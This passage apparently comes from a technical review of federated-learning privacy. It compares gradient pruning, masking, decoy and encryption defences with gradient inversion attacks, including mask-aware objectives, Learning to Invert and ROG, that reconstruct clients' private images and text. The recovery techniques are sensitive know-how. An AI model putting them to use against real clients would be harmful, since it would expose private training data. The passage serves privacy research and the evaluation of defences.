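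If distance were the right measure, random masking would be a strong competitor to dual pruning. Its typical relative distance at $p = 0.75$ is 0.87, slightly more than dual pruning reaches in the example, and it needs no ranking. The paper's comparison does not include random masking.

### Results against four attacks

Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and compared dual pruning with six other defences. Besides top-k and Soteria, which masks a single layer, these were:

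- ATS, which transforms the training images before the client computes a gradient
- PRECODE, which adds a randomised bottleneck to the model
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01
- Outpost, which combines top-k with noise

Three of the attacks assume an honest-but-curious server. R-GAP solves for the image layer by layer. Inverting Gradients, by Geiping and colleagues, matches gradients by cosine similarity, while GradInversion minimises the squared distance between them with the Adam optimiser. Each was tested on 20 single images, R-GAP on a small convolutional network because it only works on simple models. The fourth attack, by Fowl and colleagues, assumes a malicious server and was tested on batches of nine images.

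Each cell gives LPIPS, then SSIM. The "best image" column gives the lowest LPIPS and highest SSIM for the malicious server.

| Defence | R-GAP | Inverting Gradients | GradInversion | Malicious server, average | Malicious server, best image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 / 0.965 | 0.003 / 0.954 | 0.004 / 0.918 | 0.023 / 0.933 | not available | 93.62% |
| ATS, compared with the transformed image | 0.000 / 0.989 | 0.000 / 0.981 | 0.003 / 0.908 | 0.028 / 0.926 | 0.000 / 1.000 | 93.14% |
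| ATS, compared with the original | 0.020 / 0.870 | 0.108 / 0.566 | 0.094 / 0.563 | 0.150 / 0.514 | 0.011 / 0.931 | 93.14% |
| Soteria | 0.378 / 0.252 | 0.190 / 0.368 | 0.201 / 0.362 | 0.023 / 0.933 | 0.000 / 1.000 | 92.90% |
| PRECODE | not applicable | 0.371 / 0.257 | 0.453 / 0.247 | 0.025 / 0.929 | 0.000 / 1.000 | 92.83% |
| Noise | 0.373 / 0.259 | 0.268 / 0.333 | 0.343 / 0.305 | 0.023 / 0.899 | 0.000 / 1.000 | 76.01% |
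| Top-k, p = 0.8 | 0.379 / 0.249 | 0.029 / 0.769 | 0.045 / 0.697 | 0.523 / 0.038 | 0.231 / 0.224 | 93.44% |
| Outpost | 0.378 / 0.250 | 0.088 / 0.640 | 0.111 / 0.612 | 0.295 / 0.221 | 0.195 / 0.310 | 92.96% |
| Dual pruning, p = 0.8 | 0.375 / 0.248 | 0.316 / 0.287 | 0.382 / 0.199 | 0.527 / 0.051 | 0.243 / 0.365 | 93.40% |

Without a defence, Inverting Gradients rebuilt the images almost perfectly. Top-k barely prevented this, with an LPIPS of 0.029. Dual pruning raised the LPIPS to 0.316 at almost the same accuracy. PRECODE did even better against Inverting Gradients but failed completely against the malicious server. Dual pruning was the only defence without a clear failure in any column.

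Both pruning rules send about 2.2 million values from a ResNet-18 at $p = 0.8$, more than 700 for every unknown pixel value, so the difference in protection must come from which values they withhold. The largest 5% may contain information that the others lack, or zeros in those positions may mislead the attacker most because the true gradient is furthest from zero there. An attack that matches the whole vector cannot distinguish between these explanations.

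Top-k has to withhold more than 95% of the gradient to reach a similar level of protection. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 reached 73.68% accuracy with top-k at $p = 0.95$ and 74.04% with dual pruning at $p = 0.8$. The gap was much larger for a LeNet, which reached 26.75% with top-k and 32.42% with dual pruning. Dual pruning protected some networks better than others. Under the Inverting Gradients attack on CIFAR-10, the SSIM was 0.29 for the ResNet-18 but 0.44 for the small convolutional network.

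Xue and colleagues also varied the two cuts separately. They raised the ratio of withheld large values to withheld small ones from 1/15 to 1/7 and then 1/3, which at $p = 0.8$ means withholding the largest 5%, 10% and 20%. The SSIM under Inverting Gradients fell from 0.287 to 0.250 and 0.234, so most of the benefit came from the first 5%. Accuracy also fell as the ratio rose. Raising the total zeroed fraction from 0.48 to 0.8 and 0.96 lowered the SSIM under the malicious server from 0.146 to 0.051 and 0.029. Accuracy at $p = 0.96$ was 92.91%, half a point lower than at 0.8.

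### Why pruning stopped the malicious server

In the attack of Fowl and colleagues, each neuron in the inserted layer has a gradient row that adds up all the images brighter than the neuron's threshold, and the server subtracts the rows of neighbouring neurons. Suppose three images are brighter than the first threshold, and all but the target image are also brighter than the second. At one pixel, the target has a value of 0.6 and the other two images have 0.8 and 0.9. If every output error is 1, the first row contains 2.3 at that pixel and the second contains 1.7, so the server subtracts and gets the target's 0.6. But if the client has withheld the 1.7, the server gets 2.3, a mixture of all three images.

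Both pruning rules create such gaps because they apply to every layer, including the one the server inserted. Soteria changes only one layer near the end of the network and leaves the inserted layer untouched. Its average scores were the same as with no defence. The server also recovered the images that ATS had transformed, some of which still resembled the originals.

Adding noise also failed, perhaps because the noise was small compared with the gradient in the inserted layer. The best reconstruction was almost exact, with an LPIPS below 0.000001, which is consistent with this explanation. Xue and colleagues instead suggest that random errors cancel because the server adds up many gradient values. But the published formula subtracts only two neighbouring rows, which would combine their errors rather than cancel them.

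The success of pruning here depends on the server not adjusting for missing values. The server could skip every pixel for which one of the two values is missing. With random masking at $p = 0.8$, both values would survive at only 4% of pixels. Top-k and dual pruning may leave many more complete pairs, because neighbouring rows contain nearly the same images, so their values tend to be similar in size. A server using the trap weights of Boenisch and colleagues would not need pairs, since it tries to get a single image into each row. Xue and colleagues tested only the subtraction attack.

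### The largest values and error feedback

Dual pruning needs error feedback more than top-k does because it withholds the values that affect training most. Xue and colleagues found that models trained without error feedback performed poorly and some failed to converge, while adding it brought accuracy close to the undefended baseline. Omitting error feedback harmed larger networks less, which they attribute to redundant parameters that can go without updates.

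But error feedback does not fit this rule well. Suppose the eight-number gradient stays the same in every round and the client always withholds the largest value and the five smallest:

| Round | Gradient plus memory | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, −5, 3, −2, 1, 1, −0.5, 0.5) | −5 and 3 |
| 2 | (16, −5, 3, −4, 2, 2, −1, 1) | −5 and −4 |
| 3 | (24, −5, 6, −2, 3, 3, −1.5, 1.5) | 6 and −5 |

The first value in the memory grows by 8 each round, so it is always the largest and the client never sends it. With top-k, a stored value instead grows until the client has to send it.

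This undermines the convergence proof, which assumes that the rule always sends at least a fixed share of the squared length. In the example, that share falls from 33% to 13% to 9% and continues towards zero. Real gradients vary from batch to batch, so a stored value can shrink enough to be sent, but some parameters may still go a long time without an update from a particular client. Privacy may also suffer, because the client may send large values from its current gradient if old values fill the places reserved for the largest.

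Ranking by size is much faster than Soteria, taking 1.8 seconds per epoch to select the values for a ResNet-18, compared with 863. Xue and colleagues also propose an aligned version, in which one randomly chosen client announces the positions of its largest values and every client sends only the values at those positions. This reduced traffic from 52 to 27 megabytes per epoch, but they have not studied its privacy. Kato and colleagues' attack identified labels from top-k positions alone, so the announcement could expose that client's labels to all the others.

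### Soteria and the masking of one layer

*Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) chooses what to withhold by examining which part of the network leaks data. Its method, now known as Soteria, protects the input to one fully connected layer. This input, called the representation, is the list of features that earlier layers have extracted from the image.

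The analysis starts from the gradient as the outer product of output error and input. Examples from different classes tend to leave their features in different rows of the gradient, so the features stay well separated when a client has few classes. When each client held two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, an attacker could estimate a class's average features with a correlation of 0.98–0.99 to the true values. The correlation fell to 0.18–0.48 when the data was evenly mixed. For the two-class clients, making ten passes over the local data instead of one lowered it to 0.70–0.82.

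Soteria zeroes a limited number of features, choosing those whose removal should change the reconstructed image most. For feature $r_i$, the score is

$$\left\lVert r_i\,(\nabla_X r_i)^{-1} \right\rVert$$

where $\nabla_X r_i$ describes how strongly the feature responds to changes in the image $X$. A feature gets a high score if it is large but responds weakly to the image, because only a big change in the image could bring it to zero. Take a feature with a value of 2 that changes by 0.5 per unit change in the image, and another with a value of 3 that changes by 3. Their scores are 4 and 1, so the client zeroes the first, although it is smaller.

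The derivation assumes that the attacker can invert the feature extractor, so that each set of features corresponds to one image. Real extractors often discard detail, so the score is a heuristic rather than an exact measure of protection.

Zeroing a feature removes a whole column from that layer's weight gradient, so no row of the gradient contains the feature. Masking scattered entries does not have the same effect, since an attacker can often recover an input value from another row.

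Sun and colleagues tested their defence against DLG and the attack of Geiping and colleagues. They report that the mean squared error of the reconstructed images was up to 160 times that under other defences, with no loss of model accuracy. They also found that DLG could not reconstruct images from the convolutional layers' gradients alone, and took this as evidence that the representation is the essential cause of leakage.

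That conclusion relied on a weak attack. *Safeguarding Federated Learning from Data Reconstruction Attacks via Gradient Dropout* (Sotthiwat, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer attack reached an SSIM of 0.704 on ImageNet when it ignored the protected layer, compared with 0.034 when it tried to match that layer too. The other layers still contained most of the information the attacker needed. *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022) also disputes that Soteria gives provable privacy.

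### Withholding large values but keeping them at home

A simpler option is to withhold only the largest gradient values. *Preserving data privacy in federated learning through large gradient pruning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proposed this defence and showed that it could work, but did not give a theoretical explanation of why.

In the eight-number example, withholding 8 and −5 gives a relative distance of 0.92 at $p = 0.25$. This is greater than the distance dual pruning achieves at $p = 0.75$, but the server receives six values instead of two, so a mask-aware attacker would have three times as many equations.

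The obvious problem is accuracy. Chu, Yang and colleagues, in *PriPrune* (2024), reduce the damage by letting the client keep using what it withholds. Their clients train models that are already pruned to save computation, and send weights rather than gradients. PriPrune adds a second mask:

1. The client trains its model and finds the weights with the largest gradients.
2. It leaves those weights out of the message to the server but stores their trained values.
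3. In the next round, it puts the stored values back into the model it receives and continues training.

Pseudo-pruning is so named because it removes weights only from the message the client sends. It may protect privacy in a second way. Gradient matching requires the attacker to know the model on which the client computed its gradient, and after the first round the server no longer knows the client's stored weights.

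As it trains, the client learns a probability $q$ of withholding each weight, using a loss with three terms. The first measures accuracy. The second, proportional to $-a\log q$, penalises sending a weight whose gradient makes up a large share $a$ of its layer's total. The third, proportional to $q$, penalises withholding too much. Without the accuracy term, the best $q$ within a layer would be proportional to $a$, up to a maximum of 1.

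Chu and colleagues measured leakage by normalised mutual information, which estimates how much a reconstruction has in common with the original. Their attack first identifies which weights are missing, so it is a stronger test than one that treats every missing weight as one that training reduced to zero.

| Original pruning method | FEMNIST, alone | FEMNIST, with PriPrune | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with PriPrune |
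|---|---|---|---|---|
| PruneFL | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| FedDST | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| SynFlow | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| SNIP | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The first entry in the table is the paper's main result, a 45.5% reduction on the handwritten characters of FEMNIST without a loss of accuracy. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was smaller, and only 0.02 with SNIP. This may be because PriPrune withheld less on CIFAR-10, where it shortened the client's message by 16%, compared with 32% on FEMNIST.

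They also compared masks with a fixed rate of 30%. Withholding the weights with the largest gradients protected the images better than withholding random ones, but harmed accuracy more. Since the attack recovered the mask, this comparison is better evidence that large gradients contain especially useful information than the tests of dual pruning are.

The paper also derives an upper limit on the information in an update, but it helps little in choosing the pruning rate $p$. Raising $p$ from 0 to 1 directly lowers the limit by less than one bit, while each independent gradient value adds about four bits to it.

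### Gradient Dropout and decoy values

The server can see the gaps left by all these masks. Sotthiwat and colleagues try to hide them by putting random numbers in place of the withheld values. If $p$ is the share replaced, the client treats each gradient value as follows:

1. With probability $1-p$, divide the value by $1-p$ and send the result.
2. Otherwise, send a random number from a bell curve centred on zero.

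With $p = 0.4$, the client would send a gradient value of 3 as 5 with probability 0.6, and otherwise replace it with a decoy. The average is still 3 because the decoys average zero. Strictly speaking, this mixes random masking with added noise, since the message need not contain any zeros.

On CIFAR-10 with batches of eight, Gradient Dropout kept the SSIM below 0.2 against four attacks, and accuracy was about 88%, compared with 89% without a defence. Adding noise to every value lowered accuracy by at least 12 points for the same SSIM. Even with $p = 0.9$, accuracy fell by only about three points. For single ImageNet photographs, a $p$ of just 0.2 reduced the SSIM from 0.986 to 0.024.

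Removing 20% of the values is unlikely to have done this on its own, since the other 80% were still in the message. The decoys that replaced them had a standard deviation of 0.005, and their total squared size was about the same as that of noise of 0.0022 on every value. In the same test, noise of 0.001 on every value gave an SSIM of 0.186, and noise of 0.01 gave 0.021. The decoys may therefore have provided most of the protection by giving the attacker false values to match.

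The defence is weaker if an attacker can recognise the decoys. Sotthiwat and colleagues show that decoys and real values overlap substantially in one layer, but do not claim that the two are indistinguishable. Only about one decoy in 16,000 would exceed 0.02 in absolute value, so an attacker could treat almost any larger number as real. The researchers also replaced ReLU with sigmoid. In a ReLU network, an inactive neuron's row would contain exact zeros, and decoys would stand out among them.

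Gradient Dropout has been tested against two attacks designed for altered gradients. Mjölnir uses a diffusion model to clean the gradient before inverting it, and Wu and colleagues' attack learns to map gradients directly to images. Both could roughly recover objects when the client added ordinary noise. Neither could when the client used Gradient Dropout at $p = 0.4$, although Wu and colleagues' attack recovered coarse colours at best. These results are encouraging, but both tests used a small network, LeNet-5.

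### Encrypting the chosen values

Discarding large values protects the client but impairs training. Selective encryption avoids this conflict by encrypting the chosen values instead of discarding them. Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up encrypted updates without reading them, but encrypting everything can multiply communication and computation by 10 to 100. Encrypting only part of the gradient reduces this overhead, and the model still receives every value.

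An attacker cannot read encrypted gradient values. In *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker recognises these values and leaves them out when comparing gradients, rather than treating them as zeros. Their experiments therefore test how much an attacker can recover from the remaining values.

They compared four measures of importance:

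- sensitivity, or how strongly a gradient value responds to changes in the input
- the product of the gradient value and its weight
- the size of the gradient value
- the size of the weight

For each measure, they looked for the smallest encrypted share that kept LPIPS at 0.3 or higher for images, or ROUGE-1 (a word-overlap score) at 0.2 or lower for text. The attacker knew the label and had the gradient of a single example. LAMP is a gradient-matching attack for text, and *DAGER* is the exact attack on attention layers.

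| Attack, model and data | Sensitivity | Gradient × weight | Gradient size | Weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting Gradients, LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 30% | 20% | 20% | not reached |
| Inverting Gradients, larger CNN, CIFAR-100 | 30% | 30% | 20% | not reached |
| LAMP, BERT, CoLA | not reached | 60% | 40% | not reached |
| LAMP, GPT-2, CoLA | not reached | 50% | 10% | not reached |
| LAMP, GPT-2, SST-2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | not reached |
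| *DAGER*, GPT-2, CoLA | 0.5% | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |
| *DAGER*, GPT-2, SST-2 | 0.2% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |

Gradient size was the best or joint best measure against every gradient-matching attack, and it requires no extra computation by the client. Sensitivity took about half an hour to compute for the larger image network and was not feasible for the language models without an approximation.

The information useful for gradient matching also seems to be spread across layers. Gradient matching still reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.71 on CoLA when all of GPT-2's attention layers, about 23% of its parameters, were encrypted. Encrypting the largest 10% of gradient values, in any layer, reduced this to 0.2 or less. A client that protects only one type of layer can therefore encrypt more than twice as many values and still leak most of the words.

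Even at these thresholds, the remaining values may still contain the information. After encrypting 20% of the LeNet's gradient, the client still exposes about 71,000 values, or 23 for each unknown pixel value. The theory behind the gradient-size measure has the same weakness as the argument for dual pruning. Gu and colleagues assume that the attacker's dummy gradient is random in the encrypted positions, then conclude that the reconstruction must be far from the original. But if the attacker finds the right image from the other values, that image's gradient will also match in the encrypted positions.

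The results are also tentative because the samples were small and outcomes varied widely between examples. The image tests used ten photographs, and the LAMP tests used five sentences per dataset.

The best measure also depends on the attack. Encrypting just 0.2% of the gradient, chosen by the size of the corresponding weights, stopped *DAGER*, but this method never reached the target against gradient matching. Gu and colleagues suggest that *DAGER* relies on a small part of the attention layers, where large weights tend to be. Since a client does not know which attack the server will use, gradient size is the safest of the four measures, provided the client encrypts a large enough share to protect against gradient matching.

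## Attacks that take the zeros into account

An attacker can avoid treating the zeros as real gradient values by changing one term in the attack's formula. The client cannot prevent this, because it sends the surviving values with their positions. An attack's failure without this change is weak evidence that a defence works. In several cases where a defence had reportedly worked, it failed when researchers repeated the test with the change.

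### The corrected objective

Let $g$ be the client's true gradient, $\tilde g$ the sparsified version it sends, and $g'$ the gradient of the attacker's dummy image. Let $m_j$ be 1 where the client sent a value and 0 where it withheld one. The squared distance used in an ordinary attack then splits into two sums:

$$\lVert g'-\tilde g\rVert^2 = \sum_{m_j=1}(g'_j-g_j)^2 + \sum_{m_j=0}(g'_j)^2$$

The first sum measures how well the dummy image reproduces the values that the client sent. The second penalises any image whose gradient is not zero in the withheld positions. The private image's gradient was not zero there, so the penalty applies to it too and the search moves towards some other image. A mask-aware attack drops the second sum:

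$$\min_{x'}\ \sum_j m_j\,(g'_j-\tilde g_j)^2$$

Suppose the client applies top-k at $p = 0.75$ to the eight-number gradient from earlier and sends (8, −5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The attacker compares the private image with three others:

| Image | Its gradient | Ordinary distance | Mask-aware distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | (8, −5, 3, −2, 1, 1, −0.5, 0.5) | 15.5 | 0 |
| A | (7, −4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
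| B | (8, −5, −3, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 13 | 0 |
| C | (8, −5, −9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 81 | 0 |

The ordinary attack ranks image A above the private image, even though A matches neither of the values that the client sent. The mask-aware attack rejects A and gives the private image a perfect score.

With cosine distance, the correction is even smaller:

$$1-\frac{\langle g',\tilde g\rangle}{\lVert m\odot g'\rVert\,\lVert\tilde g\rVert}$$

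Here $m\odot g'$ is the dummy gradient with zeros in the withheld positions. The numerator is the same as in the ordinary attack, because the zeros in $\tilde g$ already cancel those entries. Only the length of the dummy gradient changes. Wu and colleagues made this correction to their baseline attacks because, they explained, the ordinary formula forces too many values of the dummy gradient towards zero.

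The attacker can also apply the client's pruning rule to the dummy gradient instead of reusing the client's mask. This doesn't help against random masking, because the positions are unrelated to the data. With top-k it rules out image C, since a client holding C would have sent −9 and withheld −5. But the distance jumps whenever an entry enters or leaves the top $k$, which makes the search harder. An attacker could instead keep the client's mask and penalise only withheld entries that are larger in magnitude than the smallest value sent.

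Image B passes both tests, so a zero distance doesn't prove that the attacker has found the private image. The number of images that pass depends on how many independent equations remain compared with the number of unknowns. The search can also get stuck before it reaches any of these images.

The private image does not always have zero distance either. When several clients' gradients are summed, a position may contain a value from only one client, while the attacker's dummy gradient adds up contributions from all of them. A server that sees only the sum does not know which client sent which values and cannot correct for this with a single mask.

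Error feedback also disrupts the match, because a delayed value includes earlier gradients. But sending a value clears the client's memory at that position. If the client sends the same position in the next round, the new value contains only the current gradient, multiplied by the learning rate. In the top-k example of error feedback, the server received 8 at the first position in both rounds, and the second 8 came entirely from the second gradient. An attacker can therefore restrict the comparison to positions that the client sent in two consecutive rounds, although this leaves fewer equations.

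The server can easily get the mask when the client sends weights from a pruned model. In the Sparse Gradient Inversion attack of Chu and colleagues, the server counts every weight that is exactly zero as missing. The published algorithm applies the resulting mask to the client's update but not to the dummy gradient, so the private image gives zero distance between the two only if the software computes the dummy gradient for the surviving weights alone.

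### Three pruning defences tested again

*SVDefense* (Luo, Yau and Song, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of an attack with and without knowledge of the defence. Both versions used the method of Geiping and colleagues on MNIST digits. In the informed version, an honest-but-curious server detected the zeros in the received gradient and pruned the dummy gradient in the same way.

The defences tested were magnitude pruning at $p = 0.9$, Soteria with 80% of the gradient in the fully connected layers withheld, and dual pruning with the smallest 75% and largest 5% withheld.

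| Defence | PSNR, ordinary attack | PSNR, adaptive attack | LPIPS, ordinary attack | LPIPS, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 12.9 dB | 36.1 dB | 0.499 | 0.022 |
| Soteria | 10.8 dB | 38.7 dB | 0.648 | 0.016 |
| Dual pruning | 9.7 dB | 35.6 dB | 0.619 | 0.025 |

With magnitude pruning, the typical pixel error fell from about 23% of the brightness range to less than 2%. The client sent the same values in both tests, so the attack, not missing information, caused the poor reconstructions in the ordinary test.

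The results help explain why dual pruning did so much better than top-k in the tests of Xue and colleagues. Dual pruning also beat magnitude pruning in these tests, by about 3 dB under the ordinary attack but only half a decibel under the adaptive one, so most of its apparent advantage on MNIST came from misleading the attacker. The comparison isn't quite even, since dual pruning sent twice as many values. The largest values may still contain some extra information, but withholding them did not protect these images.

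MNIST images are easy to reconstruct because they are simple shapes on a black background, and the comparison has no undefended baseline to show how much pruning still reduced the quality of the attacker's reconstructions. Luo and colleagues were also arguing for their own defence, which replaces each layer's gradient with a simpler approximation and so changes every value. Even with these reservations, the gap of more than 20 dB is too large for the original claims about the three defences to hold.

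### Mimicking the client's computation

Ignoring part of a gradient can defeat other defences too. In *Combining Variational Modeling with Partial Gradient Perturbation to Prevent Deep Gradient Leakage*, Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022) attacked PRECODE, their earlier defence, which adds a randomised bottleneck near the end of the model. The gradients of the bottleneck and the layers after it change randomly on every attempt, so an attack that tries to match them fails. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack reached an SSIM of 0.01. When the attacker left those layers out of the comparison, SSIM rose to 1.00. This attack took about three times as many steps as one on an undefended model.

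A 2024 rework of that study gives a more general principle. Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022), in *Combining Stochastic Defenses to Resist Gradient Inversion*, argue that an attacker can get around the defence by effectively mimicking how the client computes its gradient. Their Gradient Pruning Inversion Attack targets pruned gradients. They found that no single defence gave enough protection against attacks designed for it.

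The original study tested pruning only against the ordinary attack, so its leakage scores are a lower bound. It used a network with four fully connected hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, pruned each layer separately, and attacked 128 images one at a time, with known labels. The accuracy figures come from a model trained by ten clients.

| Dataset | p | Test accuracy | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
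| MNIST | 0 | 98.83% | 1.00 | 60.1 dB | 0.00 |
| MNIST | 0.9 | 95.02% | 0.94 | 27.6 dB | 0.11 |
| MNIST | 0.99 | 64.93% | 0.72 | 16.0 dB | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 59.91% | 1.00 | 59.5 dB | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 55.31% | 0.87 | 23.5 dB | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 42.14% | 0.43 | 14.5 dB | 0.40 |

At $p = 0.9$, the images leaked almost completely even though the attacker treated the zeros as true gradient values. This is plausible for a fully connected ReLU network. Its gradient from a single image already contains many zeros, so the largest 10% of entries probably contain most of the squared length, and treating the rest as zero adds little error. At $p = 0.99$, the client still sends about 63,000 values, or about 20 for each unknown in a CIFAR-10 image, so an attack that accounts for the mask could plausibly do better than an SSIM of 0.43.

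Scheliga and colleagues count a defence as sufficient if SSIM falls below 0.4. Pruning did not achieve this on either dataset, although it had already lowered accuracy by 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on MNIST. They therefore dropped pruning from their tests on other networks.

The accuracy figures also cast further doubt on a strange result in their 2021 paper on PRECODE, where zeroing 10% of the gradient reduced a similar network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance. Here, zeroing 90% lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points.

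### Learning to Invert

Wu and colleagues avoid the problem of designing an objective for each defence by training a network to do the inversion. Their attack, Learning to Invert, assumes an honest-but-curious server that has public data similar to the client's:

1. Compute the gradient of each public image on the shared model.
2. Apply the client's defence to each gradient, such as top-k at $p = 0.99$.
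3. Train a network to produce the image from its defended gradient.
4. Give the network the gradient that the client actually sent.

Every gradient the network trains on is missing values in the same way, so the zeros don't have to be marked as missing. The network learns which images tend to produce the surviving values, and with top-k it can also learn from their positions.

For images, the inversion network had three layers and took about 1.5 hours to train on one graphics card. It learns to invert the gradients of a model with particular weights, so a server attacking clients in many rounds would probably have to retrain it as the weights changed.

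The tests used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the separate 50,000-image training set as the public data. The two baselines were GI-GIP, which searches with an image generator trained on similar data, and the attack of Geiping and colleagues. Both used the mask-aware cosine distance on pruned gradients. The table gives the mean squared error without a defence and with top-k at $p = 0.99$.

| Network and number of images | Geiping and colleagues | GI-GIP | Learning to Invert |
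|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, one | 0.022 → 0.138 | 0.001 → 0.043 | 0.004 → 0.029 |
| LeNet, four | 0.105 → 0.169 | 0.009 → 0.180 | 0.015 → 0.031 |
| ResNet-20, one | 0.120 → 0.171 | 0.062 → 0.238 | 0.018 → 0.023 |
| ResNet-20, four | 0.125 → 0.195 | 0.086 → 0.231 | 0.038 → 0.038 |

(The paper defines its pruning rate in two incompatible ways, one of which would withhold only 1% of the gradient. The steep rise in the baselines' errors fits $p = 0.99$.)

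Without any attack, guessing a plain picture in the dataset's average colour gives a mean squared error of about 0.06, because CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25. Almost all the baseline results at $p = 0.99$ are worse than that, but Learning to Invert reached 0.023 from the same ResNet-20 gradients. The surviving values therefore contained information that the two searches failed to use, even with the mask-aware objective. This means the failure of a mask-aware attack does not prove that the mask removed the information.

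In the ResNet-20 rows, the attack of Geiping and colleagues already had an error of 0.120 without any pruning, so its failure at $p = 0.99$ is not evidence that the defence works. In the rows with four images, Wu and colleagues pruned each image's gradient before summing the gradients. The baselines' mask could not show which image had contributed to which position, which may explain some of the baselines' errors.

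For single images at $p = 0.99$, Learning to Invert produced reconstructions with roughly the right colours and shapes, and sometimes a recognisable object, but little fine detail. Their SSIM was 0.378 on LeNet and 0.349 on ResNet-20, and their LPIPS was 0.47 and 0.54 respectively. The LPIPS scores are similar to those Huang and colleagues reported for their most heavily pruned gradients.

### When the public data differ from the private data

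The attacker does not need much public data if it resembles the private data. On LeNet with single images, 5,000 public images worked nearly as well as 50,000, and 500 were still enough to beat both baselines on pruned gradients.

Wu and colleagues then split CIFAR-10 into two halves with different classes. They trained the model on one half and took most of the attacker's public images from the other. With only 250 public images from the client's classes, the attack had a lower error than the better baseline. With no images from those classes, its error was very high.

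They partly repaired this by generating extra training images. They converted the public images into frequencies, measured the mean and variance of each frequency, and drew random new images with the same statistics. The new images show nothing recognisable, but they vary from pixel to pixel roughly as photographs do. With them, the error on pruned gradients was 0.045, compared with 0.029 when the attacker had all the right classes. GI-GIP did slightly better, at 0.043, but its generator had been trained on the right kind of image. A plain average picture gives an error of 0.06, which is not much worse. Pruning a LeNet at $p = 0.99$ therefore seems to let this attack recover fairly little from a client whose data resembles no public data.

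Text was more exposed. At $p = 0.99$, even the version of the attack trained on random words recovered most of the tokens in short Wikipedia passages, while the baseline, TAG, lost more than half its accuracy. TAG also compared only the surviving values, so treating zeros as measurements does not explain this loss.

The attack reconstructed the private sentence "the weights made the rope stretch over the pulley" as "the weights kept the rope stretched broke the pulley". Most of the wrong words in its reconstructions were common ones such as "the". TAG also put correct words in the wrong places and inserted unrelated ones. A reader could learn the subject of the private sentence from either attack, but could not rely on any single word.

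### A smaller search space and a repair network

*Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* presents an attack called ROG that reduces the number of unknowns. The attacker is again an honest-but-curious server. It knows the labels and can use public images to train other networks. The attack has four steps:

1. Shrink a random 128 × 128 dummy image to 32 × 32, which reduces the unknowns from 49,152 to 3,072.
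2. Enlarge the small image again and compute its gradient on the shared model.
3. Adjust the small image until this gradient is close to the one the client sent.
4. Enlarge the result and pass it through a network trained to repair blurred and noisy pictures.

The test was harder than most because each client trained on 16 ImageNet photographs for five passes before sending its update. Geiping and colleagues' attack failed in this setting even with the full gradient. ROG produced recognisable pictures from the full gradient of a LeNet, and also after top-k at $p = 0.95$. The evidence for the top-k result is a small set of pictures, which look similar to the originals but do not allow a precise comparison with other settings.

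ROG's published objective matches the whole received gradient, including the zeros. The attack may still have worked because top-k keeps most of the gradient's squared length, so the zeros add little to the distance. The smaller search space probably helped too. A search over individual pixels can fit false zeros by adding speckles, but ROG searches over a 32 × 32 image enlarged to four times its width, which can't contain such fine detail.

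Both parts of the method were necessary. Without the repair network, the attack on full gradients produced blurred, distorted pictures with some visible structure. Searching over all the pixels and then repairing the result produced unrecognisable pictures, even after 20,000 steps instead of 100. Together, the two parts improved LPIPS from 0.7 to 0.2.

The repair network can add detail that was not in the gradient. The search determines one colour for roughly every 4 × 4 block of pixels, and enlarging the result gives only smooth transitions between blocks. Sharp edges, fur, feathers and lettering have to come from what the network learned in training. Its training images and the private photographs both came from ImageNet, so the texture it added had a good chance of being right. On X-rays or scanned letters, the same network might add convincing edges in the wrong places. The outline and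 colours of a repaired picture are therefore better evidence of the private image than its fine detail.

### Recovery and plausible guesses

An attacker always knows something about the data before seeing the gradient. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the attacker gives to image $x$ beforehand, known as the prior. If the client sends exact values with a random mask, then after seeing them the attacker should believe

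$$P(x \mid \tilde g, m) \propto \begin{cases} P(x) & \text{if the gradient of } x \text{ matches every value sent} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If only the private image and near-copies of it match the shared gradient, the attacker recovers the record whatever the prior. If many different images match, the gradient doesn't identify the private one, and the attacker returns the most plausible image under the prior. At $p = 1$, the client sends nothing, so every image matches and the output is purely a guess, although a good image generator would still produce a convincing photograph.

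A clear picture is evidence of leakage only if it is close to the original. The ROG paper shows this with a second version of the attack, which searches the outputs of an image generator, BigGAN, for one that resembles ROG's rough reconstruction. The attacker gives BigGAN the correct class, so the search starts from a random picture of, say, an American robin, and then adjusts the bird's size, posture and surroundings.

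For the robin, this made the picture cleaner but less accurate, lowering SSIM from 0.836 to 0.285 and PSNR from 20.8 to 15.3 dB. Its content matched the original better, though. When an image classifier labelled it and the original with tags such as "beak", "orange" and "twig", the share of tags in common rose from 0.25 to 0.60.

That 0.60 can be compared with the score for random pictures from the same class, which shared about 0.25 of their tags with the generated ones, with a PSNR of 7.7 dB and an SSIM of 0.07. The attack had therefore learned something about this particular photograph beyond its class. However, ROG's original reconstruction of the robin did no better than a random robin on tags, although it was far closer on every pixel measure. Judging such an attack therefore requires deciding whether the secret is the exact picture or what it shows.

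The generated version failed on photographs with several main objects, where the search sometimes did not converge. With human faces, it did not reveal the person's identity. A generator can produce a believable face that belongs to someone else, which is a poor reconstruction but could still harm anyone the attacker misidentifies.

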